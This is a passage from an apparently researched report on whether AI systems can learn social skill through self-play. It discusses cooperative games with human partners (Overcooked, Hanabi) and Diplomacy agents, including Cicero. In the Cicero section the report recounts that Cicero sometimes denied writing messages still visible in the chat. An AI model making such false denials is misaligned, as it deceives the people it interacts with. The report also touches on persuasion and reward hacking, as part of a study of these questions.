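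They doubt that autocurricula alone are enough, because the lessons can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They think humans escaped this because of their exceptionally long cultural memory. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that in two-player zero-sum games, the strategies worth playing at a high level narrow to a small set that beat one another in a circle, so the players stop meeting anything new. They conclude that innovation can keep building on itself only outside such games, where the minimax guarantee no longer holds.

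Self-play may also teach the wrong skills. Two copies of a model that bargain with each other get better at handling each other. If the buyer's copy comes to rely on bluffs that no human buyer would try, the seller's copy gets increasingly difficult practice against tactics it will never face from people.

### Civilisation and scale

In the June 2025 interview with Latent Space, Noam Brown said that people in caveman times were anatomically the same as people today, but built no semiconductors and never went to the moon. He attributes the progress since then to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He called current AI systems "the cavemen of AI" and said that billions of them interacting over a long period could produce things far beyond what they can do now.

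Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues have a similar view of human culture, in which language lets a group store what its members learn and build on it. They admit that each mechanism they describe has had only partial success in AI. For instance, copying successful neighbours spreads good ideas, but when inventing takes a lot of effort, copiers can displace inventors.

The analogy between human societies and language models that talk only to each other is weak in two places. First, human societies were also in contact with the physical world, where failed crops and collapsed bridges discredited some bad ideas. The models have no such check. Second, people differ from one another more than the models do. Sutskever said that models from different companies are so alike because they pretrain on the same data, and he wasn't sure how much value copies of himself would add. But he suggested that competition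 could lead agents to take different approaches, since an agent gains little by repeating a rival's.

It is also unclear whether civilisation has improved people's social skill as it has improved their engineering. People today build better bridges than the Romans did, but they may be no better at consoling a widow or winning over a hostile crowd. Institutions that help people cooperate have improved more clearly, but Leibo and colleagues credit those to groups, not to individuals.

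Brown's other argument concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. For a long time he thought developers had to build in explicit models of other agents. He now thinks AI models develop this understanding by themselves as they become larger and more capable. If he is right, version (a) of the proposal looks more promising, because copies of a large language model already start with a fair understanding of people. But self-play also looks less necessary, since social skill might come from larger models and broader training without special practice.

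### Predicting people and influencing them

Understanding what people want may still not be enough to influence them. A model trained on transcripts learns what tends to follow each move, but influencing someone requires predicting how a different move would change the outcome. What usually follows a move can differ from what the move causes, even for moves that sellers make every day.

Suppose 100 keen buyers and 100 reluctant ones visit a dealer. The sellers can see who needs persuading, so they offer a discount to 10 of the keen buyers and 90 of the reluctant ones.

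| Buyers | Offered a discount | Of these, bought | Not offered one | Of these, bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Reluctant | 90 | 36 (40%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 45 (45%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

The discount makes a sale more likely with both kinds of buyer. But overall, 45% of the buyers who got a discount bought a car, compared with 74% of those who didn't. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds will therefore predict fewer sales with a discount than without one. A system trained against that model to maximise sales will stop offering discounts. It will then sell 100 cars, while the sellers in the model's training data sold 119. It would have sold 130 if it had offered everyone the discount.

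More practice against the same model of human behaviour won't correct a mistake that comes from the model. Some sceptics conclude that a system has to practise either on real people, which is expensive, or on a stand-in that reacts as people would, which may not exist. On this view, AI systems could remain socially clumsy even when they are very capable in other ways.

One good reply is that a transcript often shows what the seller saw. If reluctant buyers tend to say they are only looking, a model that reads the whole conversation can compare similar buyers with and without a discount and correctly estimate the discount's effect. The estimate will still be wrong where sellers acted on something the transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice. Another good reply is that companies with popular chatbots don't need to hire practice partners, because their users already argue with the chatbots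 and sometimes say they have changed their minds. A company could vary its chatbot's approach at random and compare the results, although users might object to being used for practice.

### What a closed loop can and cannot learn

A more general argument is that a system can't learn new facts about people by talking to itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, prove a version of this for models that train on data they generate themselves. Let $X$ be what the model is trying to learn, in this case how people react, and let $P_t$ be the model's parameters at round $t$. The *mutual information* $I(P_t;X)$ measures how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about $X$. If neither the data generation nor the training uses any outside signal about $X$, then

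$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X)$$

The new parameters depend only on the old ones and on random noise unrelated to $X$, so self-play can't add information about $X$. For example, if a model of the ultimatum game wrongly puts the chance that people accept an offer of 1 at 60%, playing against itself will give it no evidence of the error, however many games it plays.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain why this kind of result can mislead. Standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in every Go position from the rules alone and so would have nothing more to learn. But AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, became superhuman without human data, and Finzi and colleagues write that to say it learned little or nothing is "clearly missing the mark". They define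 a measure, *epiplexity*, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and show that computation alone can increase it. They caution that the extra structure may not help with a given task.

Self-play can't discover how people react, but it can work out what to do once their reactions are known. If a proposer in the ultimatum game has the right acceptance rates, finding the best offer takes only arithmetic. In a negotiation with dozens of turns, the same kind of calculation may be too hard for any human. Skill at Go consists entirely of such calculation, and the disagreement is over how much of social skill does too.

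Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment, though in mathematics, using R-Zero, a method in which one model poses problems, another answers them, and the most common answer counts as correct. Over 15 rounds, accuracy on problems reserved for testing peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. The theorem is compatible with both the rise and the fall because it limits how much information the model has, not how well the model uses it. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to continued training on answers the model could already produce.

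### Who keeps score

According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), self-play in games escapes this limit because the rules and the final result provide a check from outside the model. *Self-Play By Analogy* argues that language offers no such check because it has no evident rules or clear winner, so models that talk among themselves get no signal that would improve their use of it.

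The post's author supports this with two comparisons. People cut off from other speakers of their language develop a dialect, and models would probably drift from human language in the same way. Like-minded people who discuss a question tend to end up with more extreme views, partly because most of the arguments they hear favour the same side. A model talking to itself has only the arguments it started with. The author expects its beliefs to become more consistent but not more accurate, though is very unsure about this.

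In version (b) of the proposal, the penalty addresses the problem of dialect by keeping the copies close to human language. To address the lack of a clear winner, *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) proposes many narrow games instead of one broad one, each with rules for the exchange and a score for every player at the end. Nobody knows how to score conversation in general, but it is easy to score whether two parties reached a deal and at what price. An overseer would then only have to judge which games had been useful on the whole, which needs less precision than scoring every sentence. Brown replies that models already do well without a clear score, citing Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports.

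Schaul accepts that his scheme still depends on good feedback, because a learner can't correct the feedback it learns from. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they have to come from outside the training loop. A reward model trained on those ratings can run inside the loop, but it risks reward hacking. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* similarly acknowledges that where nobody can check the answers, the quality of the reward model limits how good the trained model can become.

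The objection is weak for haggling, because the price can serve as the score, but it is much stronger for consoling someone. A developer could invent many narrow games about grief and still not know whether a high score meant that anyone had been consoled.

### How much room there is above the best humans

Even with perfect feedback, there may be little left to learn about social reasoning. An adult can soon learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, after which extra intelligence doesn't help. Chess and mathematics leave far more room for skill, and both have clear rules and little luck. Social success depends heavily on luck, including timing and other people's moods, and people who notice a trick stop falling for it. Politicians who look like geniuses have often succeeded only once, in circumstances that suited them. So the best possible social reasoner might be only slightly better than the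 best humans. Some sceptics add that evolution has long favoured skill at persuasion but never favoured skill at mathematics, so the easy improvements in persuasion have probably already been made.

As an example of a low ceiling, suppose that out of 100 possible donors, 45 will give and 45 will refuse whatever anyone says, and 10 could go either way. An ordinary fundraiser wins over 3 of the 10, an excellent one 6 and a perfect one all 10. Their totals are 48, 51 and 55 donations, so perfection makes little difference in any one conversation. But over a million conversations, the perfect fundraiser would bring in 40,000 more donations than the excellent one.

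The excellent fundraiser may also be far from the ceiling. Another fundraiser might win over a different 6 of the 10, and a system that could tell which style suited which donor would beat both without inventing anything. Evolution was limited by brain size. Leibo and colleagues describe a theory that human intelligence grew through competition to manipulate others, until anatomy prevented brains from growing any further. AI developers don't face that constraint. Import AI reports that AI systems have already out-persuaded expert humans in text, so those experts can't have been at the ceiling there.

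People's resistance does create a problem for version (c). An autocurriculum comes from rivals that improve, as people do when they catch on to a trick. A fixed simulator does not improve, so a trick that works on it once will keep working, and training will reward the system for relying on it.

### What experiments could settle

To test whether practice or scale matters more, researchers could train one copy of a model by self-play and another by ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Real people would then interact with both copies and with a larger model that had no self-play. If Sutskever is right, the self-play copy should do best at bargaining and gain little at comforting people. If theory of mind comes with scale, as Brown thinks, the larger model should do about as well as the self-play copy.

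Another comparison would show how much social skill depends on facts about people. Researchers would choose a group whose customs hardly appear in the training data, then give one copy of a model a million simulated conversations and another copy a few hundred real ones with members of the group. Those who stress the closed loop should expect the real conversations to help more, while those who think social skill is mostly a matter of working out consequences should expect the simulated practice to help more, or at least nearly as much.

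The dispute about prediction and influence may be the easiest to test. A model of human behaviour trained on sales transcripts would forecast the effect of a discount, and sellers would then test the forecast by offering the discount to randomly chosen buyers. Sceptics expect that a model can predict ordinary transcripts well and still get this effect wrong.

Testing for a ceiling would take longer, because the same people would have to deal with the system for months. If the ceiling is low, the system's results should level off near those of the best humans and fall as people catch on, whereas if it is high, the system should keep its lead. The testers would have to keep changing the tasks, because developers would soon train their systems to pass a fixed test. The forum post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* raises this objection to fixed tests, and its author also doubts that persuading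 a debate judge reveals much about persuasion elsewhere.

Researchers can't rerun thousands of years of civilisation with billions of AI systems, but they could test Brown's argument on a smaller scale by varying the number and variety of agents that train together while holding total computing fixed. The argument implies that larger and more varied groups should learn more. However, no experiment can settle what counts as a good outcome for two friends who have quarrelled. An experiment might show that one approach gets them talking again sooner and another leaves them better friends a year later, but someone would still have to decide which result to reward.

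## Cooperative games with human partners

In a fully cooperative game, both players receive the same score, so nobody has to decide whose interests count. Since 2019, researchers have used such games to test whether skills an AI system learned by playing with copies of itself also work with human strangers.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play's success at Go doesn't show that it will work with human partners. In their zero-sum example, the AI picks a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative version, the AI picks a move that earns both players 8 points if the human replies perfectly, but the human errs and they get 1, the worst possible result.

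### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that pose different problems. In one, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop and block each other unless they go in the same direction.

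For each kitchen, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of humans and trained a human model by imitation on half of them. They then compared three kinds of agent. One learned by self-play and another by playing with a population of agents that trained together. The third began with self-play and gradually switched to training with the human model, as in version (c) of the proposal.

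Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people playing with this agent also outscored pairs of humans.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for soup there while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they kept to one direction and repeatedly bumped into the human until the human gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the route the human had chosen.

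In Carroll's study, the agent trained with a human model had a smaller advantage over self-play agents when the partners were real people than when the partner was a second human model kept for testing. The researchers guess that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation model couldn't do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also found that learned human models did not cover the full range of play in the human games from Carroll's study.

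Carroll and colleagues mention another possible explanation for their result. The human model acts more randomly than a self-play copy, so an agent that practises with it meets more situations, and this variety may have helped rather than the model's resemblance to humans. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent through self-play in many different kitchens.

### Hanabi and private conventions

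Hanabi is a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team earns a point for each card it plays in ascending order within its colour, up to 25 points. A player can spend a token to tell a partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number. Because these hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings by convention.

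Self-play agents also learn private conventions, which work only between agents that trained together. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. The rules treat all colours alike, so the agents arrive at these colours by chance, and training then reinforces the choice because the copies interpret the hint the same way. When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, they scored barely above zero.

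Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated by a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they pay the most, but two agents trained separately will then match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The sensible choice is the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

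Other-Play finds this solution by relabelling the game at random during training. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, $J$ is their expected joint score, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Ordinary self-play omits the relabelling. In Hanabi, $\phi$ shuffles the colours, so a card that one player sees as red may look blue to the other. The rule "red means play your newest card" then stops working, and the agents have to find conventions that don't depend on a particular colour.

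Without Other-Play, agents scored about 24 with their own training partners and 2.5 with agents from separate runs. Other-Play raised the second score to 15.3 and left the first almost unchanged. Adding a task in which agents also predicted whether their cards were playable raised the second score to 22.1.

Twenty members of a board game club played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 21 with separately trained agents of its own kind, so AI systems can share a way of playing that still confuses people.

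Shuffling the colours can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which no human partner would guess. Other-Play also requires developers to list the relabellings in advance. This is easy for coloured cards, but it is hard to see what the list would be for a social act such as an apology.

People don't necessarily like playing with an AI partner that helps them score well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions, without knowing which was which. There was no statistical difference in score, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively.

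### Varied practice without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) argue in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that practice with varied partners can replace data from human games. For their new method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play so that the agents would arrive at different conventions. They saved each agent at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gave them partners of different skill. Then they froze these partners and trained a new agent to do well with any of them. Because the partners could no longer change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

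In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soup than agents trained by self-play, with a co-trained population, or with a human model. People also preferred it to each of the others. When the researchers left the earlier, unskilled versions of its partners out of training, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

This doesn't show that human data are unnecessary, because the human model in the comparison was weak. The researchers had collected only five human games per kitchen and kept half of that data for testing. People's preference for the new agent over the one trained with this model was also only just significant (p = 0.047). Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a population large enough for Overcooked may be far too small for a richer game.

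In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran a version of the test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained agents by ordinary self-play in kitchens that a program generated at random. An agent that trains in many kitchens can't succeed by memorising which square to walk to, as it could in a single kitchen. It has to learn that onions go into pots, and it may also learn to keep out of its partner's way.

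Eighty people played with these agents in two kitchens that the agents had never seen. The agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in those kitchens, but lower than agents trained there with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and learns to predict them. However, people rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as better partners than the E3T agents, and collided with them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people can lower an agent's score when the people are playing badly.

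So self-play can produce agents that cooperate reasonably well with strangers, without any human data. But Overcooked may be too easy a test of conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents fail in the original game largely because they meet situations they never saw in training, and much less because they struggle to coordinate. This would explain why unskilled partners, random kitchens and an erratic human model all help. It also makes the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely much more plausible. Gessler and colleagues built a harder version of the game in which the players have different information, and there experience of every situation is no longer enough to coordinate well.

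### A larger human model

Hanabi depends more on conventions, and human data have been tested better there. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with about 240,000 games from an online platform. They trained a human model by imitation and improved it with a search that stayed close to human play. They then trained an agent to work with the improved model, with a penalty for moves that humans were unlikely to make. A simpler agent learned a best response to the original imitation model, without a penalty.

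The researchers recruited 56 testers of varying skill. Each played with both agents and with a human expert who had more than 500 hours of experience, without knowing which was which. A team that lost all its lives scored zero, so the results aren't comparable with those for Other-Play.

| Testers | Average with human expert | With simpler agent | With agent kept close to human play |
|---|---|---|---|
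| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

This is close to the comparison needed to test whether an AI surpasses humans. Both agents did better than the human experts overall, though the standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points leave the size of the lead uncertain. With expert testers, however, the human experts were clearly better partners. Hu, Wu and colleagues think this is because experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, and few such experts play on the site that supplied the data. An AI system may therefore be a good partner for the general public before it is one for people with strong conventions of their own.

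The simpler agent had averaged 23.19 with the model it trained against, but it scored only 16.73 with people. Part of that drop reflects the beginners among the testers, but the researchers also suspect that the agent had adapted to flaws in the model. In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 with the agent kept close to human play and 21.21 with the simpler one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

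### Tests from 2026

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained several agents by self-play across many kitchens, froze them at different stages of training, and then trained a new agent to play with them in varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires some understanding of the partner. When it played with 73 people in two unfamiliar kitchens, it earned the highest score of the six methods tested, and people rated it the most adaptable. The comparison did not include E3T, which had scored highest in the study by Jha and colleagues.

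Zhang and colleagues also found that agents can still form private conventions when only the environment is varied. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two locations. Agents trained only with varied locations did well with their usual partners, but with new partners in new places they earned about half as much as agents trained with the combined method.

AI agents still find it harder to work with people than with other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested another way of creating varied partners in a study with 40 people. Teams of a human and an AI generally scored lower than teams of two AIs, which the paper attributes to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

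Language models are another source of knowledge about conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could write programs that play well with unfamiliar partners. The models had two hours to revise their programs and could test them only in self-play. In Hanabi, the researchers paired the programs with a bot that follows a set of conventions used by human players. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 5.6 with this bot. Fable's programs averaged 14.9, or 20.3 when the model had a written description of the conventions.

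Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play with a penalty for departing from the programs' moves. This is close to version (b) of the proposal, but uses a written account of human customs instead of a model trained on human games. The best network scored 22.0 with the same bot, more than the bot scores with a copy of itself. It also scored 21.8 with bots trained on human games, which *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced as stand-ins for people. The experiment used no live human partners, so it is still unknown whether people would find these agents easy to play with.

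### Strangers who can't talk

Pairing an agent with strangers directly tests whether its conventions transfer to them, but the players in these experiments can hardly communicate. Overcooked players can only move and handle objects, and Hanabi players have a small set of hints. Hu, Wu and colleagues turned off the chat function. Two cooks who could talk would settle which way to walk in a few words, so private conventions may matter less in conversation than these experiments suggest. But language also gives people many more ways to misunderstand each other, which these games don't test.

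The games also remove conflicts of interest. Both cooks want the soup made, so neither gains by lying about it or has to persuade the other to make it. An agent that does well may have learned to predict where its partner will go next, which is a useful part of social reasoning, but it has had no practice at bargaining or judging whom to trust.

Most of the games are between strangers and last only a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about longer relationships. In two Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of humans improved from one episode to the next as they worked out shared strategies, while human-AI pairs performed about the same throughout. An agent trained to do well in a first game with someone may have no way to build on that experience. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that future agents should adapt to each player over repeated games. Such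 an agent would need a human model that also changes with experience, unlike the imitation models in these experiments.

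## Diplomacy, where self-play needed a human model

Diplomacy has the conflicts of interest that Overcooked and Hanabi lack. In this board game, seven players each command a European power just before the First World War and compete for 34 *supply centres*. Whoever gets 18 wins. Each turn begins with private talks in pairs, where players can promise anything but don't have to keep their word. Then everyone writes orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit attacking alone can't dislodge a defender, so it needs support from other units, which may belong to another player. Players need allies, but only one player can win, so alliances often end in betrayal.

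In the *no-press* version, players can't talk and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves. Many games end in a draw, and a common scoring system then divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player holds. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### Training without human games

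In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play, starting from random moves. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders in one turn, and a strong move may need several orders to fit together. DORA used one neural network to suggest promising actions and another to estimate how good a position was for each player. On every turn, it applied regret matching to these actions to find an approximate equilibrium, then trained both networks on the result. It also tried changing a few neighbouring units' orders and kept the changes that worked better.

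The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. A program trained only to beat DORA won more than 85% of its games by exploiting a weakness the human players hadn't found, so DORA had still not reached an exact equilibrium.

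With seven players, the results changed completely. One agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier agents, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run was alone |
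| Agent that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among agents with human habits, and those agents did very badly among copies of DORA. This looks more like a clash of conventions than a difference in skill, because agents from two training runs of DORA also did badly with each other. A supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so if two allies each have a good plan but the plans differ, both attacks fail.

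The agent first trained on human games then used similar self-play, and it beat SearchBot easily. Its best version kept using the original human-trained network to suggest actions during self-play, which the researchers stopped early. Self-play evidently improved the agent for a while but also moved it away from the habits that made it a usable ally.

### A penalty for unfamiliar moves

Imitating people keeps those habits but can produce a weaker player than the people imitated. Jacob and colleagues describe Maia, a chess program trained to predict the moves of players at a given rating. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 played worse than they did, except in very fast games. Players at that level calculate ahead, while the program only reproduced the moves they tend to make.

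Jacob and colleagues added a search to Maia, a chess model trained to imitate human play. The search looked ahead but favoured moves a human was likely to make, and it raised Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, the same method raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the search both improved predictions and won more than 90% of games against the imitation model alone. It added the assumption that people are trying to win, which is safe in chess, but no new data about them.

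For Diplomacy, they developed a related method called piKL, which uses the same penalty as version (b) of the proposal. With the penalty written out in full, each player maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence from the human policy $\tau$. For each action $a$, it takes the ratio between how often the policy chooses the action and how often a human would. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the actions the policy chooses. The result is zero for a policy that copies humans exactly, and it is large for one that often does what people almost never do. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score from action $a$, the best policy is

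$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose Italy has promised to support Austria but could attack instead. Supporting Austria gives Italy an expected score of 20%, and attacking gives 22%. Human players support Austria 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. With a large $\lambda$ of 0.1, Italy attacks 12% of the time, hardly more than a human would. With $\lambda=0.01$ it attacks 45% of the time, and with $\lambda=0.001$ practically always. If attacking gave 40% instead of 22%, even a player with $\lambda=0.1$ would attack 45% of the time. So the penalty keeps a player close to human habits mainly when the player would gain little by departing from them.

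In a real position, the value of attacking also depends on what the other players do. The algorithm therefore works out a policy for every player, recalculates the expected scores and repeats.

Diplodocus, an agent Bakhtin and colleagues built in 2022, models different people with different values of $\lambda$. Some players stick to familiar moves while others rely more on calculation, and an agent has no way to identify them in advance. On each iteration, the algorithm therefore draws a value for every player from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

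Using a range of $\lambda$ values also changes how often the agent expects people to blunder. Suppose the imitation model gives a 10% chance to a move that would lose a player 10 points of score, and the only alternative is a sound move. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01, the predicted chance falls to about one in 200,000. With the range, it is about 1%. An agent that relies on the imitation model's estimate will set traps that people rarely fall into, and an agent that uses the single value will be unprepared when someone makes a mistake.

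Diplodocus itself plays with $\lambda=0.0001$, so it usually picks the move with the highest expected score. On the first turn, it uses 0.01 instead to make its openings more varied and humanlike. Hu and colleagues also used a range of $\lambda$ values in Hanabi, to represent partners of different skill.

### Diplodocus among people

The researchers ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. DORA learned by self-play alone, as in version (a) of the proposal. BRBot learned a best response to a fixed imitation model, as in version (c). The two forms of Diplodocus trained with the penalty, as in version (b). Diplodocus-High used $\lambda$ values of 0.01 and 0.1, while Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1.

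| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranking covers agents and people who played at least five games, and it adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played. DORA, which had beaten top humans at the two-player game, was close to an average player at the full one. Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, which is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Its 4-point lead over BRBot could easily be luck. The tournament therefore gives good evidence that a human model helps, but much weaker evidence about the best way to use one.

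Diplodocus did better than BRBot in other tests. In games among various AI agents, the two forms of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a form of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

The tournament also left open whether Diplodocus was better than the best humans. The second-placed player, a human, averaged a score of 25% over 13 games, and the gap to first place was well within the margin of error. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

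Diplodocus found new ideas even though it stayed close to human play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, one of Cicero's developers, recalls that Diplodocus played Germany mainly as a naval power, although people traditionally rely on its armies. In one game, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres early on when he was playing Austria. Players would often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus still finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas in his own play. These are one person's recollections, but they suggest that good human players could still improve at a game they had studied for decades.

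### How Cicero planned and talked

Adding conversation brings back the risk that copies will drift from human language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which avoided this by learning its language from people and its strategy largely from self-play.

Cicero's dialogue model was a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games. It learned to write what a human player would, given the board, the conversation so far and a plan of moves for the sender and the recipient. Players don't attach their plans to their messages, so another model had to guess the plan behind each one. The researchers trained that model only on cases where the players seemed honest about their orders.

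To predict the other players' moves, Cicero began with a model that imitated people and took the conversation into account. It then used piKL to shift the predictions towards moves that would benefit the player making them. This let Cicero discount promises without detecting lies. If England promised to withdraw its fleet, the imitation model would predict a withdrawal, but piKL would lower the predicted chance of one if England had much to gain by attacking. In one position, Cicero was playing France and had offered England a truce. It put the chance of a withdrawal at 85% when England agreed, and the chance of an attack at about 90% when England replied that it couldn't trust France.

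Cicero then chose the move that would do best against these predictions, with a small penalty for moves a person would be unlikely to make after the same conversation. It evaluated positions with a network trained through self-play that stayed close to human behaviour. The self-play games contained no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. The researchers relied instead on the human model, which had learned how people coordinate their moves when they talk to each other.

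Cicero based its next message on a plan that paired the move it had chosen for itself with a move for the recipient. From the moves the recipient was likely to make, it picked the one that suited Cicero best. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, for example, the message would ask for that help. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message.

Several filters checked each of Cicero's messages before it went out. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter caught only 65% of the messages that didn't fit Cicero's plan. A third blocked messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning an opponent of an attack.

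Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told that one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Brown recalled in his interview with Latent Space that Cicero occasionally denied writing messages that were still visible in the chat, and that people assumed the player was tired, drunk or joking.

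Self-play taught Cicero only which moves to make, though its success is often taken as evidence that self-play can teach negotiation. Its dialogue model imitated people, and no reward trained it to be more convincing. Cicero may have had better proposals than most people, but self-play gave it no practice in presenting them. It also considered each message only for its effect on the current turn, so it could not plan how to win someone's trust over several years of the game.

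### Tactics and persuasion

Two years later, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues examined how much Cicero's messages had contributed to its play in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, four of the seven copies were silent, and the other three could send ordinary messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old human games. The most useful kind of message added an average of 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

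This test is weak evidence of how well Cicero talks to people. Copies of Cicero plan in the same way, so they can often anticipate each other without talking, and a copy won't take offence at a neighbour who never writes. Cicero also played 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. It won 20, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. A more informative comparison is between players of the same country, where Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did in every case. The averages were 7.9 and 1.0 for Austria, and 4.1 and 3.9 for Italy.

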